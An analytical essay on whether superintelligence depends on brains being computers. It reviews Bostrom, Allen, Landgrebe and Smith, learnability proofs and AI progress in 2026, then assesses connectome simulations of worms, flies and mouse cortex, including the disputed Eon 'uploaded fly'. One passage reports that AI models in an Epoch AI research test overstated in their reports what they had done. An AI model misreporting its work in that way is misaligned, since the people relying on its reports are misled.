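Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists advantages that digital minds should have over biological ones, in a passage reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Anything a brain does in under a second can therefore involve only a hundred or so steps in sequence. Signals travel along axons at 120 metres a second or less, while optical signals between processors can travel at the speed of light. In ten milliseconds, a nerve signal can travel 60 centimetres and back, while light can travel 1,500 kilometres and back. A computer could therefore be much larger than a brain without the signal delays that would make it hard for a brain of that size to work as a single unit.

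Software has advantages too. Engineers can copy a trained program as many times as their hardware allows, whereas each new human takes decades to educate. Copies could also share what they have learned by swapping files. Bostrom notes that the first brain emulations wouldn't be able to do this, because their memories would have no common format.

These comparisons measure computers against the brain, so it doesn't matter whether the brain itself computes. But the advantages help only a program that is already intelligent in some way. Processors were ten million times faster than neurons long before any program could hold a decent conversation, and an emulated mouse running a million times faster would still be limited to the thoughts a mouse can have.

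| Argument | How it uses the brain |
|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | Not at all |
| Good's plan for the first machine | Partly as a design to copy |
| Chalmers's argument from emulation | As a design to copy |
| Chalmers's argument from evolution | As proof that intelligence is possible |
| Chalmers's steps beyond human level | Not at all |
| Bostrom's digital advantages | Only for comparison |

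### Allen and the debt to neuroscience

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that the Singularity would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software, which are understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because he expected a "complexity brake", in which the more scientists learn about the brain, the more they find left to explain. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes his comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from its complete anatomy without knowing how the parts work together.

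Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen had ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*. But both men expected engineers to get much of the software by studying the brain. They disagreed mainly about how long this would take.

Allen was right that neuroscience would be slow, as nobody in 2026 can explain how a brain reasons. But the bird example suggests a different conclusion from his, because engineers built aeroplanes long before anyone could simulate a bird. AI developers did something similar by training programs on examples, which is closest to the third route on Allen's list.

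They didn't start entirely from scratch, because the units in their networks descend from the McCulloch-Pitts neuron. A typical modern unit computes

$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

where the *x*s are its inputs, the *w*s are adjustable weights that play the part of synapse strengths, and *b* shifts the threshold. A common choice for *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If *f* instead gives 1 when the total reaches zero and 0 otherwise, and every weight is 1, the unit behaves like a McCulloch-Pitts neuron with no inhibitory synapses.

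McCulloch and Pitts kept their wiring fixed. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse strengthens when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another. Good based his theory on Hebb's. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that adjusted its own weights in response to examples. Researchers later used studies of the cat's visual cortex to design image-recognition networks in which each unit processes a small patch of the picture.

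Most of the later advances owe less to biology. In the standard training method, a computer calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. Nobody has found a brain doing this in the same form. The transformer, the design behind most language models, came out of work on machine translation in 2017.

Neuroscience gave AI one very productive idea, a network of simple units with adjustable connections. The idea did not have to describe the brain accurately to be useful. McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron leaves out most of what real neurons do, yet networks descended from it work.

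### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Allen thought the necessary understanding would come late. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think it will never come. In their view, no machine can have general intelligence, because human intelligence belongs to a kind of system that mathematics cannot model adequately.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept for the sake of argument that a computer could simulate a brain if someone supplied the right equations and the exact starting state. But they deny that anyone could obtain these for about 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings. They don't claim that the mind is non-physical, or that brains solve problems no algorithm can solve.

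Their more general argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one case equals the average over many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over a large crowd of gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £90, and over many rounds almost everyone loses about 5% a round. The crowd's average is therefore a misleading guide to what happens to a typical gambler.

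Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and the world people live in are non-ergodic. The mathematical guarantees of machine learning hold only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and in a changing world new cases don't. A model can therefore do very well in training and fail later.

The argument is correct about the guarantees, but a method can work without a guarantee. People also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and they say the brain has this ability. If a physical system like the brain has it, the changing world isn't enough to explain why a machine could not.

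In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) questions how well people cope with complex systems, pointing out that our best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are good enough for us, a machine shouldn't need perfect ones. Simon also distinguishes predicting where one hurricane will land from building a model that behaves like hurricanes in general. Building an intelligent machine requires only the second, though copying a specific person may require something like the first. William Rapaport similarly argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that artificial general intelligence is practically impossible with current mathematics, and that perfection may not be necessary.

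Landgrebe and Smith also distrust AI's test scores. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems from a popular programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, presumably because their training data included them. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail to cope when tested on sequences of words or symbols that their training didn't contain.

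### The mathematics of 2026

Their paper is dated October 9, 2026. An unsolved mathematical problem is a good test of their prediction because its solution cannot be in the training data.

Nine days later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes the work. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies two other famous conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture until 2025.

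OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* attempts. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but under the hypothesis it must always grow in proportion to *n*. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the algorithm came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, and an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

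An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution, and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Leaked test answers can't explain these results. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the individual steps in a proof are familiar, and that mathematics has fixed rules while a conversation or a market doesn't. The second point is fair, since proving theorems is no evidence that a machine could run a company. But human mathematicians also work by combining familiar steps in new ways. If a proof they had failed to find for decades doesn't count as new material, it is hard to see what would. The prediction therefore looks wrong, at least for mathematics.

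The systems resemble brains only loosely, and their developers didn't have to discover how a mathematician's brain finds proofs. But people wrote most of the text from which language models first learn, and a further objection concerns this dependence on human output.

### A theorem about learning from people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable. They do not dispute that cognition is computation, and they consider the idea useful in cognitive science. But they claim that even if human behaviour comes from a program, nobody could find that program, or one like it, by learning from examples.

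They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect data on how people behave and any learning method that anyone could ever invent. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia must find a reasonably short program *A* that satisfies

$$P(A\text{ picks a human-like behaviour}) \ge \frac{h}{m} + \epsilon(n)$$

Each situation has a size *n* and offers *m* possible behaviours, of which *h* would be human-like, so a random choice would succeed with probability *h/m*. Ingenia's program only has to do better than chance, by a margin ε that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get larger. The method needs to find such a program only some of the time.

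The proof uses a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. Someone supplies strings of bits, each with a yes-or-no answer, and promises that one of two things is true: either a short program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. If Ingenia had a method that always worked, she could apply it to the strings and test whether the program it found beat the coin. But this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for 3-SAT and thousands of other problems. Hardly any computer scientists believe that such methods exist. (The new 3-SAT algorithm isn't fast in this sense, so it leaves the theorem standing.)

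Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the theorem and the conclusion drawn from it. The proof requires Ingenia's method to work on any data that a computer could efficiently generate, including data scrambled so that no pattern is visible. Human behaviour is far more regular. Chess players make legal moves, and English speakers mostly follow the language's grammar. A method could learn from such data and still fail on scrambled data.

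Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also rule out tasks computers can already do. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for photographs" throughout, the same reasoning implies that image recognition is intractable, although computers have done it well since 2012. It even implies that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey is intractable, although that task is trivial.

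A repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this kind of data is hard to learn from. It would also have to allow for learning methods that suit the data, as image-recognition networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a proof is impossible, or that human-level AI is inevitable. But the existing theorem shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

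Even a repaired proof would apply only to human-like behaviour, and superintelligence doesn't have to be human-like. A theorem-proving machine only needs to reach correct proofs, whether or not it gets stuck or bored where a person would.

### Whether machines would keep improving themselves

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, without denying that machines can be intelligent. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Cleverer machines would also face harder problems, so each generation might have to improve a great deal just to keep progress at the same pace.

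Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. Suppose half the time in an AI project is spent thinking and half running experiments. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster can finish the project only about twice as fast, unless it also needs fewer experiments. In fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear growth in performance.

These objections would be equally strong if the brain were a perfect example of a computer, because none of them is about the brain. They are also the hardest to dismiss of the objections considered here. Thorstad questions Good's assumption that a better designer can always produce an even better designer.

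The most direct evidence is how well AI systems do AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated in their reports what they had done. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

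Epoch AI also tested six recent models on its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None met its standard for employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

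These results fit Chalmers's warning that abilities may not rise together. Systems that can settle century-old problems in mathematics still do some ordinary research work worse than a competent employee. One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof, which gives developers a clear signal to train on, while it is much harder to check whether a research question is interesting. The systems of 2026 are therefore not superintelligent by the usual definition, which requires far exceeding the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No one has shown that they can sustain their own improvement, either.

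Thorstad's doubts apply to rapid self-improvement more than to superintelligence itself. Human researchers could reach superintelligence gradually, with AI as one of their tools, even without an intelligence explosion.

### If brains were not computers

If brains were not computers, the prediction of superintelligence would be only slightly weaker, and the difference would be smaller now than when Good wrote. How much weaker would depend on whether a computer could still simulate brains. If it could, the prediction would lose almost nothing, since even Chalmers's argument from emulation needs only the simulation.

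Predictions of superintelligence would face a more serious problem if Penrose were right that no computer could do everything a brain does. Human intelligence would then prove only that some physical systems can be intelligent, and computers might not be among them. Engineers might still build some other kind of intelligent machine, as Chalmers suggests, but that could take a very long time because nobody has identified the physical process such a machine would have to use.

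In 1965 this would have removed most of the evidence, because only brains were known to do original mathematics. Now computers do it too. Penrose chose mathematical understanding as his main example of something beyond computation. He could still say that the new systems understand nothing, but they found the proofs, so a computable process is enough to find proofs of this difficulty.

How the brain works could still matter for the abilities that machines lack. If judging which questions are worth asking depended on something no program could reproduce or replace, computers might surpass everyone at mathematics but never surpass the best humans at running a research group. There is no good evidence for such a barrier. The models in Epoch AI's tests did this kind of work, but badly, as one would expect if they were not yet good enough.

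No known brain has intelligence far above the human level, so the brain doesn't prove that such intelligence is possible. The best reason biology gives for thinking it possible is that evolution was limited to brains that fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and are made of slow parts. Engineers face none of those limits, whether or not the brain is a computer.

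## What simulations of worm, fly and mouse brains have reproduced

If claim (c) is true, some description coarser than a molecular one is enough to determine what a brain does. The obvious candidate is the wiring diagram. To test it, researchers map an animal's neurons and synapses, run the map as a program, and check whether the program does what the animal does. They have tried this with a worm, a fruit fly and pieces of rodent cortex.

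A failure would not refute (c), because a richer description, such as one that also lists which cells release which chemicals, would still be far less detailed than a molecular one. But wiring is the easiest thing to get from a scan, so the prospects for uploading depend a good deal on how much the wiring determines.

### From a brain to a program

The work usually goes in this order:

1. **Preserve.** Researchers treat the dead brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, and stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes show up under an electron microscope.
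2. **Slice.** A machine cuts the brain into sections tens of nanometres thick.
3. **Image.** The microscope photographs every section finely enough to show synapses.
4. **Trace.** Software follows each cell from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, puts the human part of this work at 33 person-years for the first complete fly brain.
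5. **Annotate.** Researchers sort the cells into types and estimate which transmitter each one releases, which helps to determine whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.
6. **Choose a neuron model.** This is a set of equations for how one cell responds to its input.
7. **Fit.** Modellers set the numbers that the map doesn't supply, either from earlier experiments or by adjusting them until the model behaves correctly.
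8. **Add a body.** A simulated body lets the model's output change what it senses next.

The first five steps produce the connectome. The last three add things the connectome doesn't contain, so a working model doesn't by itself show that the wiring was enough. The added numbers also tend to come from other animals because, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, data sets with both the wiring and the activity of one individual are exceptionally rare.

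For step 6, most models of whole fly brains use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models that still produces pulses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, use this version, with slightly changed notation:

$$T\,\frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i - (v_i - V_{rest}) \qquad\qquad \tau\,\frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

Here *v_i* is the voltage of neuron *i*, and *V_rest* is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts. The variable *g_i* is the input the neuron has recently received, which pushes the voltage up or down. The term in brackets is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. The input fades faster, with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds.

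When another neuron *j* fires, *g_i* jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

$$w_{ji} = \pm\,0.275 \text{ mV} \times (\text{number of synapses from } j \text{ to } i)$$

The sign is plus if *j* is excitatory and minus if it is inhibitory. If *v_i* reaches −45 millivolts, neuron *i* fires, its voltage returns to −52 millivolts, and no input can change it for the next 2.2 milliseconds.

With these values, one pulse through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses each deliver a pulse at the same moment. The model is similar to the McCulloch-Pitts neuron of 1943, but it adds a memory of recent input that lasts a few hundredths of a second, and an inhibitory synapse subtracts from the total instead of blocking the cell. Every neuron in the simulated fly brain has the same equations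 and numbers, and only the connections differ.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* was a natural first candidate for emulation because it has just 302 neurons, and biologists mapped their connections in 1986. This wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate the worm, because it shows where the synapses are but not always how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit.

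In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured the signals directly. They engineered worms whose neurons glow when active and respond to a flash of light. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron for a third or half of a second, watched the others for 30 seconds, and moved on to the next. In 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

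A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so the team couldn't simply compare these responses with the number of synapses between two cells. Instead they built a model from the connectome, stimulated each neuron in it and let the signals spread. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the model was poor at predicting the size of each response. It did worse than predicting the average response for every pair would have done.

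Wrong guesses about the synapses could explain this, so the team used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but was still poor.

Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides. Fewer pairs of neurons responded, and the results agreed somewhat better with the wiring. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses. When the team stimulated it in normal worms, three types of neuron responded strongly even though, based on the wiring, they should not have. In the mutants, they responded weakly or not at all. The team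 found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, about as fast as other pairs do.

The worms carried so many added genes that they crawled at about an eighth of the usual speed. The model's timing assumptions may also be wrong, which would exaggerate the mismatch. The RID result is harder to dismiss because it comes from comparing two groups of worms rather than from the model.

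So the wiring diagram alone doesn't determine what a worm's nervous system does. Adding a list of which cells release and detect which peptides might be enough, and researchers can already compile much of that list from gene activity. This doesn't refute claim (c), but the description it requires is longer than many people had hoped.

In 2024 researchers in Beijing published BAAIWorm, in which a detailed model of 136 neurons moves a soft simulated body towards food along the zigzag path a real worm takes. They first fitted the model's connection strengths to recordings from living worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, describes a network for forward and backward crawling. Without stimulation, its forward neurons settle at a higher level of activity than its reversal neurons, which fits other evidence that the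 worm's nervous system is biased towards moving forward. These models reproduce particular behaviours with some help from recordings, but no model yet reproduces everything a worm does.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, from a female with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues simulated an earlier version with 127,400 neurons. They took almost all their numbers from previous work and adjusted only one, the 0.275 millivolts in the equation above, so that a strong taste of sugar would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

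MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube through which a fly eats. A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar, so the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether MN9 fired. It fired in every run, but in only 1 run out of 100 when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The result depends on this fly's wiring, not just on the network's size and number of synapses.

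They had tuned the model to the behaviour used in that test, so their other tests are more informative. They bred flies in which red light switches on a single type of neuron, and tested 106 types. According to the model, 11 of these should make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. Of the 95 that should not make it extend, 4 did.

In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppressed feeding, although researchers had thought they helped attract flies to weakly salty food. Unlike bitter-sensing neurons, they could not suppress the response to very strong sugar. Both predictions held in real flies.

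The model also matched recordings from a separate circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons send signals to the same cell in this circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In both the model and real flies, only the first group strongly excited that cell, although someone reading the connectome would expect both to excite it. The second group also excites three neurons that probably inhibit the cell, and when the team silenced those three in the model, the second group was able to excite it.

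The model's failures suggest what it leaves out. Real flies extend the proboscis when researchers activate a cell type called Phantom, but the model did not predict this. Phantom appears to inhibit another inhibitory cell, which should allow cells further along to fire. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so there is no inhibition to remove. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which strongly affects feeding in real flies. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides. When they reduced an enzyme that flies need to make neuropeptides, feeding fell, as it does when they silence Usnea.

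Of the 164 predictions Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were right. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because 106 of the predictions were about whether a cell type moves the proboscis, and most don't. The model was right about 101 of these (95%), but predicting "nothing" every time would have been right about 92 (87%). On the remaining predictions, the model's accuracy was 84%. A fairer summary is probably that it found 10 of the 14 cell types that move the proboscis, with one false alarm. That is still remarkable for a model with one adjustable number and identical neurons.

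### Training a model of the fly's eye

In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. Their model had 64 types of neuron, repeated across the visual field to make tens of thousands of cells, with connections taken from the connectome. This left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. They used machine learning to adjust these numbers until the network could detect motion in videos, without fitting them to recordings of neurons. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements of real cells from 26 earlier studies.

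This is good evidence that wiring tightly constrains function, since many other networks could detect motion without having cells that behave like a fly's. But the team had to know what the circuit was for, and the method that recovers the fly's compass from its connectome also requires this knowledge. Nobody could state the purpose of most human brain circuits precisely enough to train a model this way. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Jakob Macke, who worked on the model, says he hopes such models will become accurate enough for researchers to plan experiments with them.

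### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean off virtual dust and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) credited the simulated fly with "91% behavior accuracy".

He didn't explain how Eon had measured this. The number and the brain model are the same as in Shiu and colleagues' paper, and Philip Shiu now works at Eon, so the figure almost certainly comes from that paper. If so, it is the share of the 164 predictions that proved correct. Most of those predictions were about which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis, and the simulated brain had no body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account published two days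 later, gives no accuracy figure for the fly in the video. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, a repost of an essay by Eon's co-founder, gives 95% instead, which matches the 101 correct predictions out of 106.

The technical account is much more careful than the announcement. It describes four steps that repeat every 15 milliseconds: events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, a few of its output neurons send commands to the body, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing physics-based model with 87 joints.

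| Part of the embodied fly | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons a taste or a touch activates | The connectome, run with Shiu and colleagues' model |
| Which output neurons steer, set speed, groom or feed | Earlier experiments on real flies |
| How much a given firing rate turns the body or speeds it up | Values that Eon chose by hand |
| The leg movements of walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
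| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' model, with little effect on behaviour so far |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

Eon compares this to driving a car, where the positions of the wheel and pedals are enough to predict roughly where the car will go. The comparison is fair, but it also shows that little of the visible behaviour came from the connectome. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and Eon used a handful. The brain model could signal "forward" or "left", and software that could already make the body walk produced the movements.

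The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objected to the announcement for this reason. It argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body already able to balance and walk will turn almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, into something that looks like behaviour. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's.

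Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a network that translated between the two, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who thinks any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. According to the article, Eon also used reinforcement learning, but Eon describes using links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation.

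A trained translator can make use of almost any neural activity, so we can learn little from it about the brain behind it. Eon instead uses fixed links between particular neurons and particular actions. With shuffled wiring, a taste of sugar would probably no longer make the fly eat, as in Shiu and colleagues' test, but its legs would still move whenever a "forward" signal arrived. The video is therefore some evidence that the wiring helps select the right action, but not that it produces the movements. Eon could settle much of the argument by publishing the same demonstration with shuffled wiring.

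Eon's fly also cannot learn. Its synapses never change, so it would walk up to the same food in the same way however often something unpleasant happened there. Andregg acknowledges that it can't form long-term memories. It also isn't known whether it has any memories from the fly whose brain FlyWire mapped. That fly may have learned things before it died, and its synapses may record some of them, but nobody tested what it had learned, so the model can't be checked against it. The model's visual system is a template rather than a copy of that fly's, and its body came from a scan of another fly. Because Eon's fly doesn't copy any one individual, it is not an upload in the usual sense.

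Some of Eon's people seem to agree. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, urged the company not to claim this without very good evidence. Shiu told The Transmitter that the model was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an embodied model.

### Maps that include the nerve cord

Eon had to borrow its walking partly because the FlyWire map stops at the neck. The neurons that drive a fly's legs are in the ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. On 3 September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fly's brain and ventral nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and is the largest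 brain map so far by number of neurons.

Hobbyists soon had versions of it playing *Doom* and *Minecraft*. Pinheiro (2026) reports in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* that the wiring in the *Minecraft* version compresses to about 23 megabytes, about the size of a few minutes of music. Most of these projects reveal little about flies. Mineault looked at those whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run a complete loop from sensation to movement. The developer of one, in which the fly plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, said it had learned a single track and couldn't play others. In several more, a flexible trained program produced the behavior and the connectome hardly mattered.

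In simulations of earlier nerve-cord maps, switching on a single type of command neuron produced a walking rhythm in the leg motor neurons, and a circuit of three neurons was enough to generate it. If a model of the whole nervous system could coordinate six legs this way, without trained controllers, it would be far better evidence for (c) than Eon's video. Such a model may also need to include more of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports on another combined map, which *Nature* published in June 2026. The map shows many local circuits, each linking sensors and muscles in one part of the body, which suggests that a simulation using only a few commands from the brain leaves out much of how a fly controls itself.

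### Mouse cortex

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped its whole brain at the level of synapses. The best data come from MICrONS, a consortium that published its main results in April 2025. Its researchers showed videos to a mouse while recording about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They then sliced and imaged the same tissue, a block of about a cubic millimetre with more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. This gave them both wiring and activity from the same animal, which the fly projects lacked.

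Researchers found that neurons in the mouse cortex that respond to similar features of an image connect to each other more often than the distance between them would predict, both within and between cortical areas. This shows that wiring and function are related in a mammal, but only as a tendency. Two cells that both respond to vertical edges are more likely to share a synapse, but they don't always.

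The consortium also built a "digital twin" of the visual cortex, which predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of images that weren't in its training data. This is impressive, but it doesn't test (c), because the twin is a simulation and not an emulation. It is an artificial network trained on recordings from several mice rather than built from the connectome. To test (c), someone would have to run the mapped wiring and compare its activity with the recordings. This is harder for a mouse than for a fly, because people have corrected the tracing of only a small share of the cells, and many of a cell's inputs come from outside the block.

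Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, and in 2009 he said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a model of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Each neuron had a realistic branching shape and several kinds of ion channel, which made the model far more detailed than the fly model. But the team had no connectome for the tissue, so they placed synapses by rules based on where branches came close together and on samples from real brains.

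The model reproduced several experiments that the team hadn't used to build it. In one, the neurons switched from firing together to firing separately as the level of calcium around them changed. The model didn't see, learn or control anything, so there was no behaviour to check. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project, a much larger European programme that Markram had helped to launch, partly over its narrow aims. Blue Brain ended in December 2024 without a simulated human brain or a complete mouse brain. Its history suggests that detailed models of neurons aren't enough without knowing how the neurons are wired together, and research on the worm suggests that the wiring isn't enough without the chemistry.

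### What the models leave out

The worm experiments show that some neuromodulators, a group that includes dopamine, serotonin and many neuropeptides, carry fast signals as well as changing how whole circuits respond. Hunger is a simpler example of their influence. A fly that has just eaten has nearly the same wiring as it had an hour before, but it extends its proboscis less readily for sugar. Shiu and colleagues' model doesn't represent hunger, so it always simulates a fly in the same state. Randi and colleagues point out that drifting peptides may work best in a very small animal, and that in a mammal's larger brain they might act more slowly, more weakly or over a smaller area.

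The receptors at a synapse can determine whether a signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. About a quarter of the fly's neurons seem to release glutamate, which can do either. Shiu and colleagues assumed that glutamate always inhibits. When they assumed that it excites instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the proboscis test rose from 1% to 16%. Whether a signal excites or inhibits is probably the clearest example of a molecular fact that a brain simulation needs, though a plus or minus sign for each connection may be enough to record it.

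Electrical junctions are channels that join two neurons directly and let current pass between them without a transmitter. They aren't visible in the images used to make FlyWire, and the model leaves them out. The worm's map includes them, and worms with a mutation in either *unc-7* or *unc-9*, two genes for these channels, can't crawl smoothly.

The fly models also ignore glia, although researchers have found at least one case where these cells contribute to a decision. In a 2019 experiment, young zebrafish swam in a virtual world that stopped responding to their movements. The fish struggled for a while and then gave up. Activity built up in certain glial cells with each failed attempt, and when the researchers disabled those cells, the fish gave up much less. A model with only neurons would have to produce this behaviour through some other mechanism.

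The omission that matters most for uploading is plasticity, the change of synapses with experience. A map records the synapses at one moment, but not the rules by which they were changing. A fly can learn to avoid a smell after one session of smelling it while receiving electric shocks, because dopamine weakens particular synapses in a brain region called the mushroom body. Even the compass changes with experience, as flies learn how the landmarks around them relate to their heading.

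Each of these details affects behaviour, but none of them has to be modelled molecule by molecule. Modelling hunger might take one extra number for each cell it affects, and a learning rule might take a few for each type of synapse. The evidence therefore counts against the wiring diagram as a complete description much more than it counts against (c), but it doesn't establish how many such details a model will need.

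### Two readings of the record

Andregg reads the fly results as showing how much a brain's architecture determines by itself, and there is a good case for this. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same crude equations, and the model still predicted the effects of cells that nobody had tested. It also didn't need fine tuning. Lowering its one adjustable number by 30% reduced the share of correct predictions from 91% to 85%, and raising it by 30% reduced the share to 88%. Several of the model's mistakes have an obvious cause, such as a missing peptide or the lack of background activity, so researchers can expect to reduce them.

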